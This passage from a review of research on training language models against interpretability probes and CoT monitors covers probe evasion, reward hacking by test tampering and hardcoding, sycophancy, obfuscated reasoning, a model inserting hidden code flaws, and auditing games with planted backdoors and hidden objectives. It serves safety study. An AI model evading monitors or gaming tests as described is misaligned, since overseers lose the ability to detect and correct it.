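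They compared a frozen probe with refitted ones, including a set of 16 nonlinear probes, any of which could flag a token. The scores below measure how harmful the answers to 40 held-out requests were, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One refitted probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Sixteen refitted nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

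The loss from the frozen probe went to zero while the models continued to give harmful answers. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted towards the safe side of the probe's boundary. A uniform shift like this can leave the AUROC at 1 while the probe flags nothing. Refitting the probe puts the boundary back between the two groups, so shifting both does little to lower the loss. The models can still lower it by writing answers that resemble the harmless group, which is probably why refitting changed their behaviour.

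The probe loss doesn't specify what a good answer is, though, and the trained models rarely refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The safety was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the best Llama model on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B, with its usual safety training, scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

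The honesty results were cleaner. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes on 16 layers. The probes had been fitted on honest answers and on lies a model was instructed to tell. The researchers then tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that asks a model plainly what it believes and checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47 percent to 63 percent with one linear probe per layer, 70 percent with 16 nonlinear ones and 75 percent with 16 linear ones. Answers stayed coherent, and scores on general tests remained close to the original model's. When asked to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained one objected that the animal was real. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest score on the same 100 prompts, so the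 gains are probably somewhat overstated.

To see what probes could still detect after training, they fitted new linear probes at every layer and reported the best. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models and 0.85 to 0.90 after training. For dishonesty, it was 0.99 before and 0.98 or 0.99 after. On answers from MASK, the benchmark where honesty improved, the dishonesty probes' AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after. Training lowered it only slightly, but the probes were already poor at detecting lies on MASK before training.

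The paper's title refers to a newly fitted probe. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe deteriorated by about the same amount whether or not the developer refitted the training probe.

Frequent refitting can also lead a network to encode a concept in a form that linear probes miss. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly estimated the direction that carried an unwanted concept and removed it. With 20 or more steps between updates to the direction, the network rebuilt the concept in a form that a linear probe could read. With 10 or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe read the concept almost perfectly. The network was also still using the concept, because its accuracy stayed at 80 percent, when it could have reached only 65 percent without it.

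The network had stored the concept mixed with a feature it was allowed to use. Suppose the concept *s* and the permitted feature *c* are each +1 or −1, independently, and the activations contain *c* and the product s × c. For either value of *s*, the product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is zero and a linear probe cannot detect *s*. A later layer that can multiply recovers *s* exactly, because c × (s × c) = s. This result came from a single run that removed a direction completely, which is harsher than a probe loss. In the language models trained for harmlessness, nonlinear probes did only 0.02 to 0.04 better than linear ones, so there was little sign that those models stored the concept in this way.

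### Scoring with a frozen model

Another way to keep training from distorting a probe's score is to compute it on a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model writes the text, the copy processes it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's activations then affect the score only if they change what the model writes. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector also read a fixed model, but some of the models they trained still learned to write lies that it missed. A frozen copy therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to write text that exploits the probe's errors.

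In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to find the factual claims in long answers and label each as supported or not. They then used these labels to train probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B. One probe located claims, and another estimated the chance that a claim was false.

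When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to decide in a separate exchange whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write a short response. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and only these supplied a reward:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe's score

The original Gemma read each response and scored its legibility and relevance. The reward multiplies these two scores by the probe's score, so a response that scores well on the probe but makes no sense gets almost no reward. This guards against the degenerate text that Fel and colleagues saw in their long runs, provided the judge is hard to fool.

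The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Training alone accounted for only 10 percentage points of this and successful corrections for 13. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model hallucinate less in the rest of the answer. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained Gemma hallucinated roughly 31 percent less.

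The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so its mistakes could affect both, though the researchers also checked samples by hand.

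Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the grading probes worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, reading activations from the frozen copy in one test and from the trained model in another. The success rates were nearly identical, so a developer could discard the copy after training. This comparison covered a single run and tested only ranking, so it doesn't show that a fixed threshold would still flag the same responses.

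The probe that flagged false claims had never supplied a reward. On the trained model, 85 to 88 percent of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56 to 61 percent of all false claims. The model corrected 22 percent of the false claims the probe caught, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled the rest. Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade even a frozen probe with further training, but in their runs, learning to fix mistakes seems to have been easier than evading the probe.

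### Discarding flagged answers

After seeing activations drift away from a probe during reinforcement learning, Wong and colleagues compared penalties with screening. Under screening, the developer drops all flagged answers from the update, so those answers neither gain nor lose reward. The researchers ran each setting ten times on Qwen3-4B.

Screening with a probe eliminated the drift in activations. A likely reason is that, under a penalty, hacks the probe missed earn far more than hacks it flagged, so training reinforces whatever distinguishes the two. Screening removes the flagged hacks, so training no longer makes this comparison. Missed hacks still earn their full reward, however, and some runs learned to cheat in ways the probe had never been able to detect.

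Even screening with perfect labels failed in four runs out of ten. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it passed the tests by tampering with them and didn't also solve the problem. Answers that tampered with the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training, so the model kept learning to tamper.

Wong and colleagues therefore lowered the screening threshold, so that the detector flagged more answers, and used easier training problems, so that honest work was more likely to earn a reward. Easier problems reduced cheating even without a detector. All the unmonitored runs on hard coding problems ended in cheating, compared with 60 percent of those on easy ones. For detectors that read text, the researchers used a penalty and a more capable judge model.

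They tried this in a medical chat where the model could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The probe was weak, with an AUROC of 0.65. At its first threshold it caught 18 percent of sycophantic answers, and using it as a penalty made no difference. At the lower threshold it caught 75 percent but also flagged 48 percent of the other answers. With the new design, the sycophancy rate fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Screening discarded the many honest answers that the probe wrongly flagged, whereas a penalty would have punished the model for them.

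The design helped much less in a task where the model wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by inventing details. A better judge model and a lower threshold reduced this behavior by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 percent of hallucinations in its own data but only about 30 percent of those that appeared during training. Screening and easier subjects made the probe's results slightly worse, so neither is a general fix.

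The probe's design also mattered. Early versions averaged the activations over the whole answer or read only the last token, and the model evaded them easily as its answers grew longer. Wong and colleagues replaced them with a probe that computes features for each token and learns which tokens to weight, so a short suspicious passage can still count in a long answer.

They also trained a probe on examples of the exact hack, taken from three earlier runs. It prevented cheating when they repeated those three runs, and the activations didn't drift. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but in those runs its scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for a general deception probe. Better training data therefore improved the model's behaviour but didn't keep the probe reliable.

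### How probes age

Wong and colleagues applied their penalties through the reward, with no gradient passing through the probe, but the activations still drifted. This seems to conflict with Fel and colleagues' result, but the two teams measured different things. A probe's scores can fall without changing their ranking, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. Most of the models in Wong and colleagues' penalty runs also kept cheating for hundreds of steps, so the penalty had many flagged answers to act on. In the arithmetic game, cheating disappeared within about ten updates. Not passing gradients through the probe seems to slow its decline, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

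A concept's direction can turn a long way before a probe fails. On Mistral, the direction separating harmful from harmless answers turned by as much as 62 degrees under the probe loss. Under the reward from a frozen copy, it turned by about 50 degrees, and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. If two groups of answers lie 4 units apart along a probe, and the difference between them turns by 50 degrees without changing in length, they are still 4 × cos 50°, or about 2.6 units, apart along the probe. That can be enough to tell them apart, depending on how spread out each group is. At 90 degrees the gap along the probe would be zero, and Libon and colleagues' refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees over 50 steps.

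How far the damage spreads across layers also depends on whether the probe is used as a loss or as a reward penalty. Fel and colleagues' probe loss acted at layer 19 but weakened the original probes from about layer 6 onwards, since its gradient passes through all the earlier layers. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe at layer 19 had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones. With Wong and colleagues' reward penalty at layer 22, the scores fell sharply there and somewhat at layer 18, but not at layers 9, 27 or 35. A second probe at a distant layer might therefore have detected the change in Wong and colleagues' runs, but probably not in Fel and colleagues'.

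Some drift is harmless. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, an oversensitive probe at first flagged about 60 percent of answers, though none involved cheating. Training gradually lowered the probe's scores until it flagged almost nothing, which made it more accurate on that run. A developer who saw only the falling scores couldn't have distinguished this from evasion.

Checking with a different detector is safer than reusing the one from training, but detectors can share weaknesses. In three runs where a language model served as judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same answers.

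### The four methods compared

| Paper | Training signal | Safeguard | Main result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | Internal score as a reward | No gradient through the score, and a frozen copy in some runs | Original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84–0.86 for harmfulness, against 0.58–0.64 with a loss | Models and training runs at the frontier |
| Libon and colleagues | Probe score as a loss | Refitting after each update, and a KL term on ordinary requests | Honesty on MASK rose from 47% to as much as 75%, and new probes stayed accurate | Attacks designed against the method |
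| Prasad and colleagues | Probe score as a reward | Frozen copy, and separate scores for text quality | 58% fewer hallucinations, 10 points of it from training alone | Much heavier training against the probes |
| Wong and colleagues | Probe used to filter answers, or a judge's penalty | Low threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge | Sycophancy fell by about 22 points with a probe | Larger models, and loopholes nobody knows about |

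A reward from a frozen copy has the best support so far for a developer who wants to keep an existing probe. There is good evidence that refitting changes behaviour, but it requires the developer to replace the probe.

### What a recovered probe shows

If a new linear probe can separate harmful from harmless answers, the activations still contain the information in a fairly simple form. Training could instead have removed the information or stored it in a form that linear probes can't read.

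A new probe's success at detecting harmfulness doesn't show that the model behaves well. In Libon and colleagues' experiments, models trained against frozen probes still gave harmful answers and models trained against refitted probes mostly didn't, but new probes detected harmfulness about equally well in both. The researchers fitted and tested these new probes by passing labelled answers from a dataset through each model. A probe can detect harmfulness when a model processes a harmful text, whether or not the model would write that text itself. Fel and colleagues also used fixed texts, so their results don't show how well the original probe would detect new kinds of harmful answer that a model had learned to write during training.

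These experiments also don't show that a defender without labels would find the information. Every recovery began with examples that someone had already sorted into good and bad, and a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't sort examples that way. Lies are especially hard to label because the labeler has to know what the model believes. Lies that a model is instructed to tell are easy to label, but Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors missed nearly all the lies that models told without being asked.

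Fel and colleagues searched for a classifier's flaw without using labels for it. They trained the classifier to recognise collapsed lungs in chest X-rays where every patient with the condition also had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it, so the classifier could succeed by detecting the tube. The researchers fitted an SAE to the activations of the underlying image model and kept the 120 features that best separated patients with the condition from those without it. They then asked a language model which of these features seemed to show something other than evidence of disease, and it picked out drains, electrode leads and text printed on the image. Penalising the classifier's dependence on the chosen features raised accuracy for the patient group with the lowest accuracy from 33 percent to at least 56 percent, the level the same classifier reached with balanced training data. The search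 still needed labels for the disease, and the image model was frozen, so training could not change how it represented the drains.

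## Whether interpretability should be kept out of training

Many alignment researchers would rather keep interpretability tools out of training and reserve them for testing, just as engineers withhold some data during training to measure what a model has really learned. A tool that never influenced training gives independent evidence about the finished model, because nothing in training favoured models that the tool would misread. If the tool did influence training, a reading that shows no problems may mean only that the model learned to produce such readings.

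*The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), gives the best-known statement of this position: "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques." Suppose a model produces an output X by some method M, and developers can study M with a technique T. Mowshowitz says they may train on X but never on M or T, because T is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect.

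Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI study of chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to read a coding agent's reasoning and flag cheating, such as making tests pass without fixing the program. When they added this monitor's verdict to the reward, light training produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than an agent without the monitor. With further training, the agent kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

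The set-up made hiding easy because the monitor read the agent's reasoning but not its actions, so the agent could avoid the penalty by leaving its plan out of the reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, discusses a comment by Josh Levy that makes this point. Levy suspects that honest work might have been easier to learn than hiding if the monitor had also seen the agent's actions.

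Mowshowitz thinks direct training is easy to avoid, but that any use of a tool's findings that affects a model puts some pressure on the tool. Baker and colleagues gave the example of a developer who fixes only the loopholes that a monitor finds, which may steer models towards the ones it misses, though they had not seen this happen.

### Rejecting a model and training it

Taken strictly, this would discourage developers even from rejecting a model that fails a check. Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argued that rejecting models is much safer than training them against the detector. Suppose that 10 percent of a developer's training plans would produce an aligned model, and that 90 percent of aligned models pass a test but only 10 percent of misaligned ones do. Suppose also that a small change to a model's weights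 is enough to fool the test. If the developer penalises failure during training, every model learns to pass, and the chance of an aligned one stays at about 10 percent. If the developer tries plans from the list and discards every model that fails, then

aligned share of passing models = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a phrase will find one, but a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French will find someone with a translation app. He accepts that a poor test helps little either way. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, rejecting those that fail raises the aligned share to about 2 percent.

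The 50 percent also assumes that the developer draws plans from a fixed list. A developer who studies the failures and designs new plans to pass may also raise the pass rate of misaligned models. If half of them pass instead of a tenth, the aligned share of passing models falls to 17 percent. The pressure on the tool depends on how often the developer consults it. Picking one of eight models by the tool's reading uses at most three bits of information, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Training with the reading as a reward uses it for each of the thousands of answers the model writes.

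*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment. A developer therefore can't keep every such measure out of training, and has to decide which ones are more useful held out of training than included in it.

### Nanda's case for the research

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, starts from the same observation that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Current convention allows training on a model's behaviour but discourages training on its written reasoning, and hardly anyone trains on its activations. Nanda sees no reason in principle to draw the line there. He also thinks some aims are easier to specify using a model's internals, such as getting it to behave well for the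 right reasons rather than only because it knows it is being watched.

Nanda's other premise is that interpretability had not yet been shown to work as a test set. In February 2026 he trusted no existing lie detector and regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its model reports as experimental. Developers who follow the rule might therefore give up a useful training method to protect a test that doesn't work well. Nanda says he doesn't know whether the benefits of training the most advanced models this way would outweigh the harm, and he doesn't say that developers should do it. He says only research can show how easily the tools break.

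Bronson Schoen objected that activations are the last thing left to check. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. After training on activations, there is nothing earlier in the process to check. Nanda replied that many tools can read activations. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes, activation oracles, or a probe for a different concept might still work.

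This reply weakens the case for a total ban, but it depends on the tools failing separately. If one change to the activations defeats every tool, Schoen is right.

### Conditions that might make it safe

Nanda expects training to take the easiest route to a high reward. If a model can do well at a task only by evading the detector, the detector has to be extremely robust. But if honest work gets nearly as much reward as cheating, evasion only has to be harder to learn than honesty. This fits the hallucination experiments of Prasad and colleagues, where a model could admit ignorance and still get a reward.

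A stricter version of this argument compares how hard it is for training to change the features a tool relies on and the misbehaviour it targets. For example, an AI system might resist shutdown because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Training would then keep recreating the behaviour, and a linear probe would be easy to evade. A tool that captured the deeper structure of the model's reasoning might do better against a shallow bad habit early in training. Developers who want to train on a tool should therefore be able to explain why its features are harder to change than the misbehaviour, which few could do today.

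Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, accepts Mowshowitz's rule for today's language models but thinks it might not apply to a different design. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that the brain's reward system must respond to something in people's beliefs, because people feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering. In Byrnes's theory, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors update beliefs, while rewards update desires, which score each thought or plan as good or bad. A reward that depends on a belief can then change what a person wants without directly distorting the belief.

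Byrnes soon added a correction, saying that if the system happens to try a form of deception that the detector misses, the reward will reinforce it, even though no training signal acts on the beliefs directly. Cundy and Gleave's models learned undetected lies in the same way. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, but accepts that it might not work at all. It also isn't clear how to build such a system. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which confines a training signal to chosen weights, but nobody knows whether a language model has separate weights for desires.

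*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that developers train on interpretability tools for only one round, with no capabilities training during or after it, since that would create new misbehaviour for the next round to hide. The paper compares training to natural selection. If a robot repeatedly removed the angriest half of humanity, as measured by activity in one brain region, people would eventually evolve to be angry using another region. If the robot did this only once and evolution then stopped, the survivors really would be less angry. The paper also proposes that developers run their safety evaluations on the version from before the round, trust the new version no more than the old one, and keep both equally available to the public.

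A single round of training consists of many updates, enough to badly weaken a probe in Fel and colleagues' experiments. The robot only removes people who already exist, so it is more like MacDermott's rejection of failed models. Evaluating the old version is sensible, but the result applies to the new version only if the last round of training didn't introduce new problems.

### Intentional design

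Goodfire, the interpretability company, wants to change what a model learns from each training example. Its co-founder Thomas McGrath set out this plan, which he calls intentional design, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). In his example, the training text solves simple maths problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would make the model better at maths and also make it talk like a pirate. The developer splits the gradient, the signal that says how to change the model, among the features of an SAE:

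effect on a feature = average over tokens of (the feature's activation × the overlap of its direction with the gradient)

Each feature has a plain-language label, so the developer can see that the example would strengthen features for arithmetic, pirate talk and, less expectedly, encouraging language. The developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the rest. In a more ambitious version, a language model given written principles would make this choice for every example.

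Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the text still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath calls this fighting against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. He says other algorithms can select what a model learns without this conflict, though the essay doesn't explain how they work. The general idea is to leave training another way to reduce the error, so there is less pressure to rebuild what the developer removed. He gives the frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used as an example of a simple change that held up under heavy training.

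Critics replied that choosing among components works only if the developer knows all of them and interprets them correctly. Otherwise the training pressure moves to the components nobody understands. Real SAEs leave part of the gradient unexplained. Suppose that 60 percent of an example's gradient goes to maths, 30 percent to pirate talk and 10 percent to something the SAE can't explain. If the unexplained part also makes pirate talk slightly more likely, thousands of updates could teach the model to talk like a pirate even if the developer discards the pirate-talk component.

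McGrath concedes part of this, writing that features can change meaning during training and that researchers will have to track those changes or their tools will become outdated. The critics show how the method could fail, but not how often it would. That depends on whether the unexplained part contains the unwanted lesson, and on how much the model gains by learning it.

Goodfire also has money at stake. It published the essay on the day it announced a new round of funding, and in July 2026 it opened a private trial of Silico, a platform for training language models. Its researchers produced much of the evidence that probes can survive training, including the papers by Prasad and Fel and their colleagues. Their results may well be right, but they would be more convincing if researchers with no financial stake replicated them. Nanda doubts that the largest laboratories will become paying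 customers, because they could redo the research themselves for less. He thinks companies that fine-tune open models are more likely customers.

### What experiments can settle

Nanda asked in February whether a new probe would work after a model had been trained against a frozen one, and how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it. Later experiments gave fairly encouraging answers to both. He also guessed that regularly refitting a probe would eventually leave a model that no probe could read. Libon and colleagues didn't see this in their language models, though Fel and colleagues saw something close to it for linear probes in a small artificial network.

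*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post from July 2026, reviews further evidence, mainly *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained models on coding problems where the model could see the test case and earned the most reward by hardcoding the expected answer instead of solving the problem. As the models learned to hardcode, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The share of responses that defended hardcoding as acceptable rose from 10–40 percent to 45–65 percent, so the models may have come to represent hardcoding as honest.

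The probes deteriorated even in runs where they played no part in the reward, and adding a probe penalty didn't make the drift worse. So a tool can fail as a test set even if developers never train on it. A new probe fitted to examples of hardcoding still detected the behavior with an AUROC of 1.00, but a developer would need to know what to look for before fitting one.

Written reasoning has the same weakness. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training on outputs alone can make reasoning less revealing in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning. Also, because the answer follows from the reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces that reasoning. Mowshowitz's rule allows training on outputs, so it prevents neither effect.

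Taufeeque and colleagues also trained models with the probe's score included in the reward. Some models learned to write text that the probe misjudged, for example by presenting hardcoding as good engineering or by filling the context with noise. A heavier penalty and a stronger KL term made honest models much more likely. With both high enough, the honest models passed the tests as often as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study.

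Gupta and Jenner got a worse result in *RL-Obfuscation*, where they rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe missed. About 30 percent of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so training had changed the activations themselves. But the task did not reward honesty. Together, the two studies support Nanda's view that much depends on whether training rewards honest work. Neither shows what happens when an honest solution exists but is very hard to find, the case that matters most for advanced models.

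Using several detectors may also help. The April post describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when the monitor read only the final code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When the researchers trained it against both monitors together, reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the monitor that read its reasoning. According to the post, this suggests that diverse detectors are hard to evade at the same time. However, the experiment used one fairly old model, and a more capable one might evade both monitors.

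### What depends on trust

Experiments can't show whether laboratories would use these methods carefully. Schoen argues that developers adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it makes models hide things, when they should first show that it doesn't. Developers would be tempted to use a detector that appeared to eliminate cheating, even if no independent tool could confirm the result.

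Nanda is less worried about early adoption because he thinks adding activations to a large laboratory's training system would be a great nuisance. Others in the discussion disagreed, and one estimated it would take a few days at most. If they are right, the inconvenience won't keep interpretability out of training for long.

Laboratories have also broken their own rules by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to training signals it should have been kept from. One of the errors went unnoticed for a long time. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

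OpenAI had a similar accident, and its investigation found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains why this is only partly reassuring. The faulty grader scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1 percent of those and received a lower reward for it, that would be only about 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Even so few could teach the model never to mention such goals, and an average monitorability score would hardly change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

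The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in January 2026 that developers prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. This lets each company decide when all else is not equal, and it doesn't cover activations. So someone could accept every encouraging result about probes and still oppose their use in training, because they expect that companies under commercial pressure won't keep to the conditions that made the experiments work.

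### Using some tools and holding others out

Most people in this debate could accept a compromise in which developers train on some tools and keep others only for testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the April post, said he had no strong objection in principle to training on reasoning or other internal signals. But he insisted on at least one held-out test, and said that developers must not train on anything remotely similar to it. He thinks written reasoning is the best candidate for that test. The July post favors training on probes, partly because developers can hold out other probes, trained on different data and at different layers. If training on written reasoning moves a plan into the activations, no monitor that reads only text will find it.

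McGrath would divide the tools by how much compute they use. Developers must run the training tools constantly, so these should use little compute, as SAEs do. A final test happens rarely, so it can use activation oracles or AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model. He admits that this is still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts may fail together.

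A held-out tool is useful to the extent that it catches bad behaviours the training tool misses. Suppose each tool misses 10 percent of bad behaviours. If their misses are unrelated, the held-out tool will catch 90 percent of what the training tool misses, but if both miss the same 10 percent, it will catch none of it. Those shared misses are also the behaviours that training is most likely to leave behind. Two tools can therefore both have excellent scores on ordinary tests even when the held-out tool adds nothing to the training tool.

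According to the July post, two tools may have the same blind spots from the start, or training against one may make the other worse. A developer can test for both by giving a model known bad behaviours, training against one tool, and measuring how well the others detect whatever remains. In Wong and colleagues' study, training against one judge also weakened the held-out judges.

Two tools are more likely to be independent if their designs differ. Two linear probes fitted to the same examples at neighbouring layers are nearly the same tool. A probe and an investigating agent have less in common, unless the same language model labelled the probe's examples and runs the agent. The held-out tool also needs testing on the finished model, with new examples of known misbehaviour, because ordinary training can make it less reliable.

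Developers also have to limit what they do with the results, because adjusting the training until a finding disappears amounts to training on the tool. They could return to an earlier version of the model, change the training for reasons that don't depend on the tool's details, and use a fresh tool for the next check. A separate team could run the tests and report only whether the model passed, so the developers would learn less about how to satisfy them. The April post cites a proposal by Beren Millidge to examine a model more strictly the more rounds of correction it has had, much as statisticians demand stronger evidence when they test many hypotheses.

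A model could still evade a tool for its own reasons even if the tool is kept out of training. In response to the OpenAI study, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to write down its deception.

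## Testing interpretability tools on models with planted flaws

A developer who keeps a tool out of training still needs to know whether the tool works. If it finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the tool missed something. So researchers train a known flaw into a model and see whether people or AI agents can find it with the tool's help. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

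### The rules of an auditing game

In an auditing game, a red team chooses a flaw, trains a model to have it, and checks that it appears. Auditors who don't know what the flaw is or how the red team produced it then have limited time to investigate the model, sometimes with access to its weights or a sample of its training data. The red team or a referee compares the auditors' report with the planted flaw.

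The organisers have to define success in advance, because a vague accusation fits almost any model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, required auditors to assign at least 90 percent confidence of guilt to every guilty model and no more than 50 percent to any innocent one. A referee also had to rate the clarity of the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7. Without the innocent models, an auditor could get a perfect score by accusing every model.

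### Planted triggers in image classifiers

An early benchmark used Trojans, which make a network misbehave when the input contains a trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in an ImageNet photograph classifier. Four responded to a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face, and four to a visual style, such as wood grain. The other four responded to an everyday object, so the classifier might label a photograph containing a fork "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles worked 82 to 100 percent of the time and the objects 31 to 43 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

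The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools on images that contained a pasted trigger. Most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Even a perfect saliency map would have limited use, because an engineer looking for an unknown trigger has no images that contain it.

Nine other tools needed no such images and generated new pictures designed to produce the faulty answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight. Guessing would get 12.5 percent right, and people got no more than 50 percent right with any single tool. None of the tools worked on the style triggers. People who saw pictures from all nine tools did slightly better than people who saw only the best tool's pictures, but the difference could have been due to chance.

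These scores are low for a fairly easy test. The list always included the right answer, and a planted trigger usually has a stronger link to the network's output than an ordinary bug does. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) gives the earlier result as 49 percent. The competition removed the first advantage by keeping four new triggers secret (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Entrants could look for them by any means.

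### Adversarial features that people can recognise

The best tools in Casper and colleagues' benchmark came from research on attacks. Engineers learn little from an ordinary adversarial example, because the change looks like noise. In 2021, Casper and two other researchers had described a way to produce changes that people can recognise. They adjusted the internal settings of an image generator, rather than pixels, until it produced a patch that fooled the classifier. They also required the patch to keep working when they transformed it, which ruled out many fragile pixel patterns.

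If patches that make a network label images "cicada" keep showing prongs and a handle, the network may have linked forks with cicadas. The engineer can test this hypothesis on real photographs of forks. The test is necessary because the patches may also contain a pattern that people can't see, and that pattern may cause the label instead.

One of the two new tools in the 2023 benchmark automates part of this testing. It takes the generated patches, finds natural images that produce similar activations in the network, and pastes those images into other photographs to see which ones change the classifier's answer. This gives an engineer a real object that causes the error, which is easier to describe than a generated shape.

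### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game for language models is in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The red team wanted a model that would do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing all 52, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five. The only thing connecting these behaviours was the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so the red team could be confident about its motive. They also trained the model never to admit this motive.

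Four teams investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, they were all told one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had only ordinary API access and no training data to search, failed. The training data were decisive because a small part of them described the 52 errors, and a team that found those documents had nearly the whole answer.

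The fastest team used an SAE to find the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, so finding them did not require using the model.

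The SAE did better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the data for similar text only finds more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking, and switching the error features on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. The researchers still didn't conclude that interpretability helps in real audits, because a real flaw may have no small set of documents that explains it.

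### A game the auditors lost

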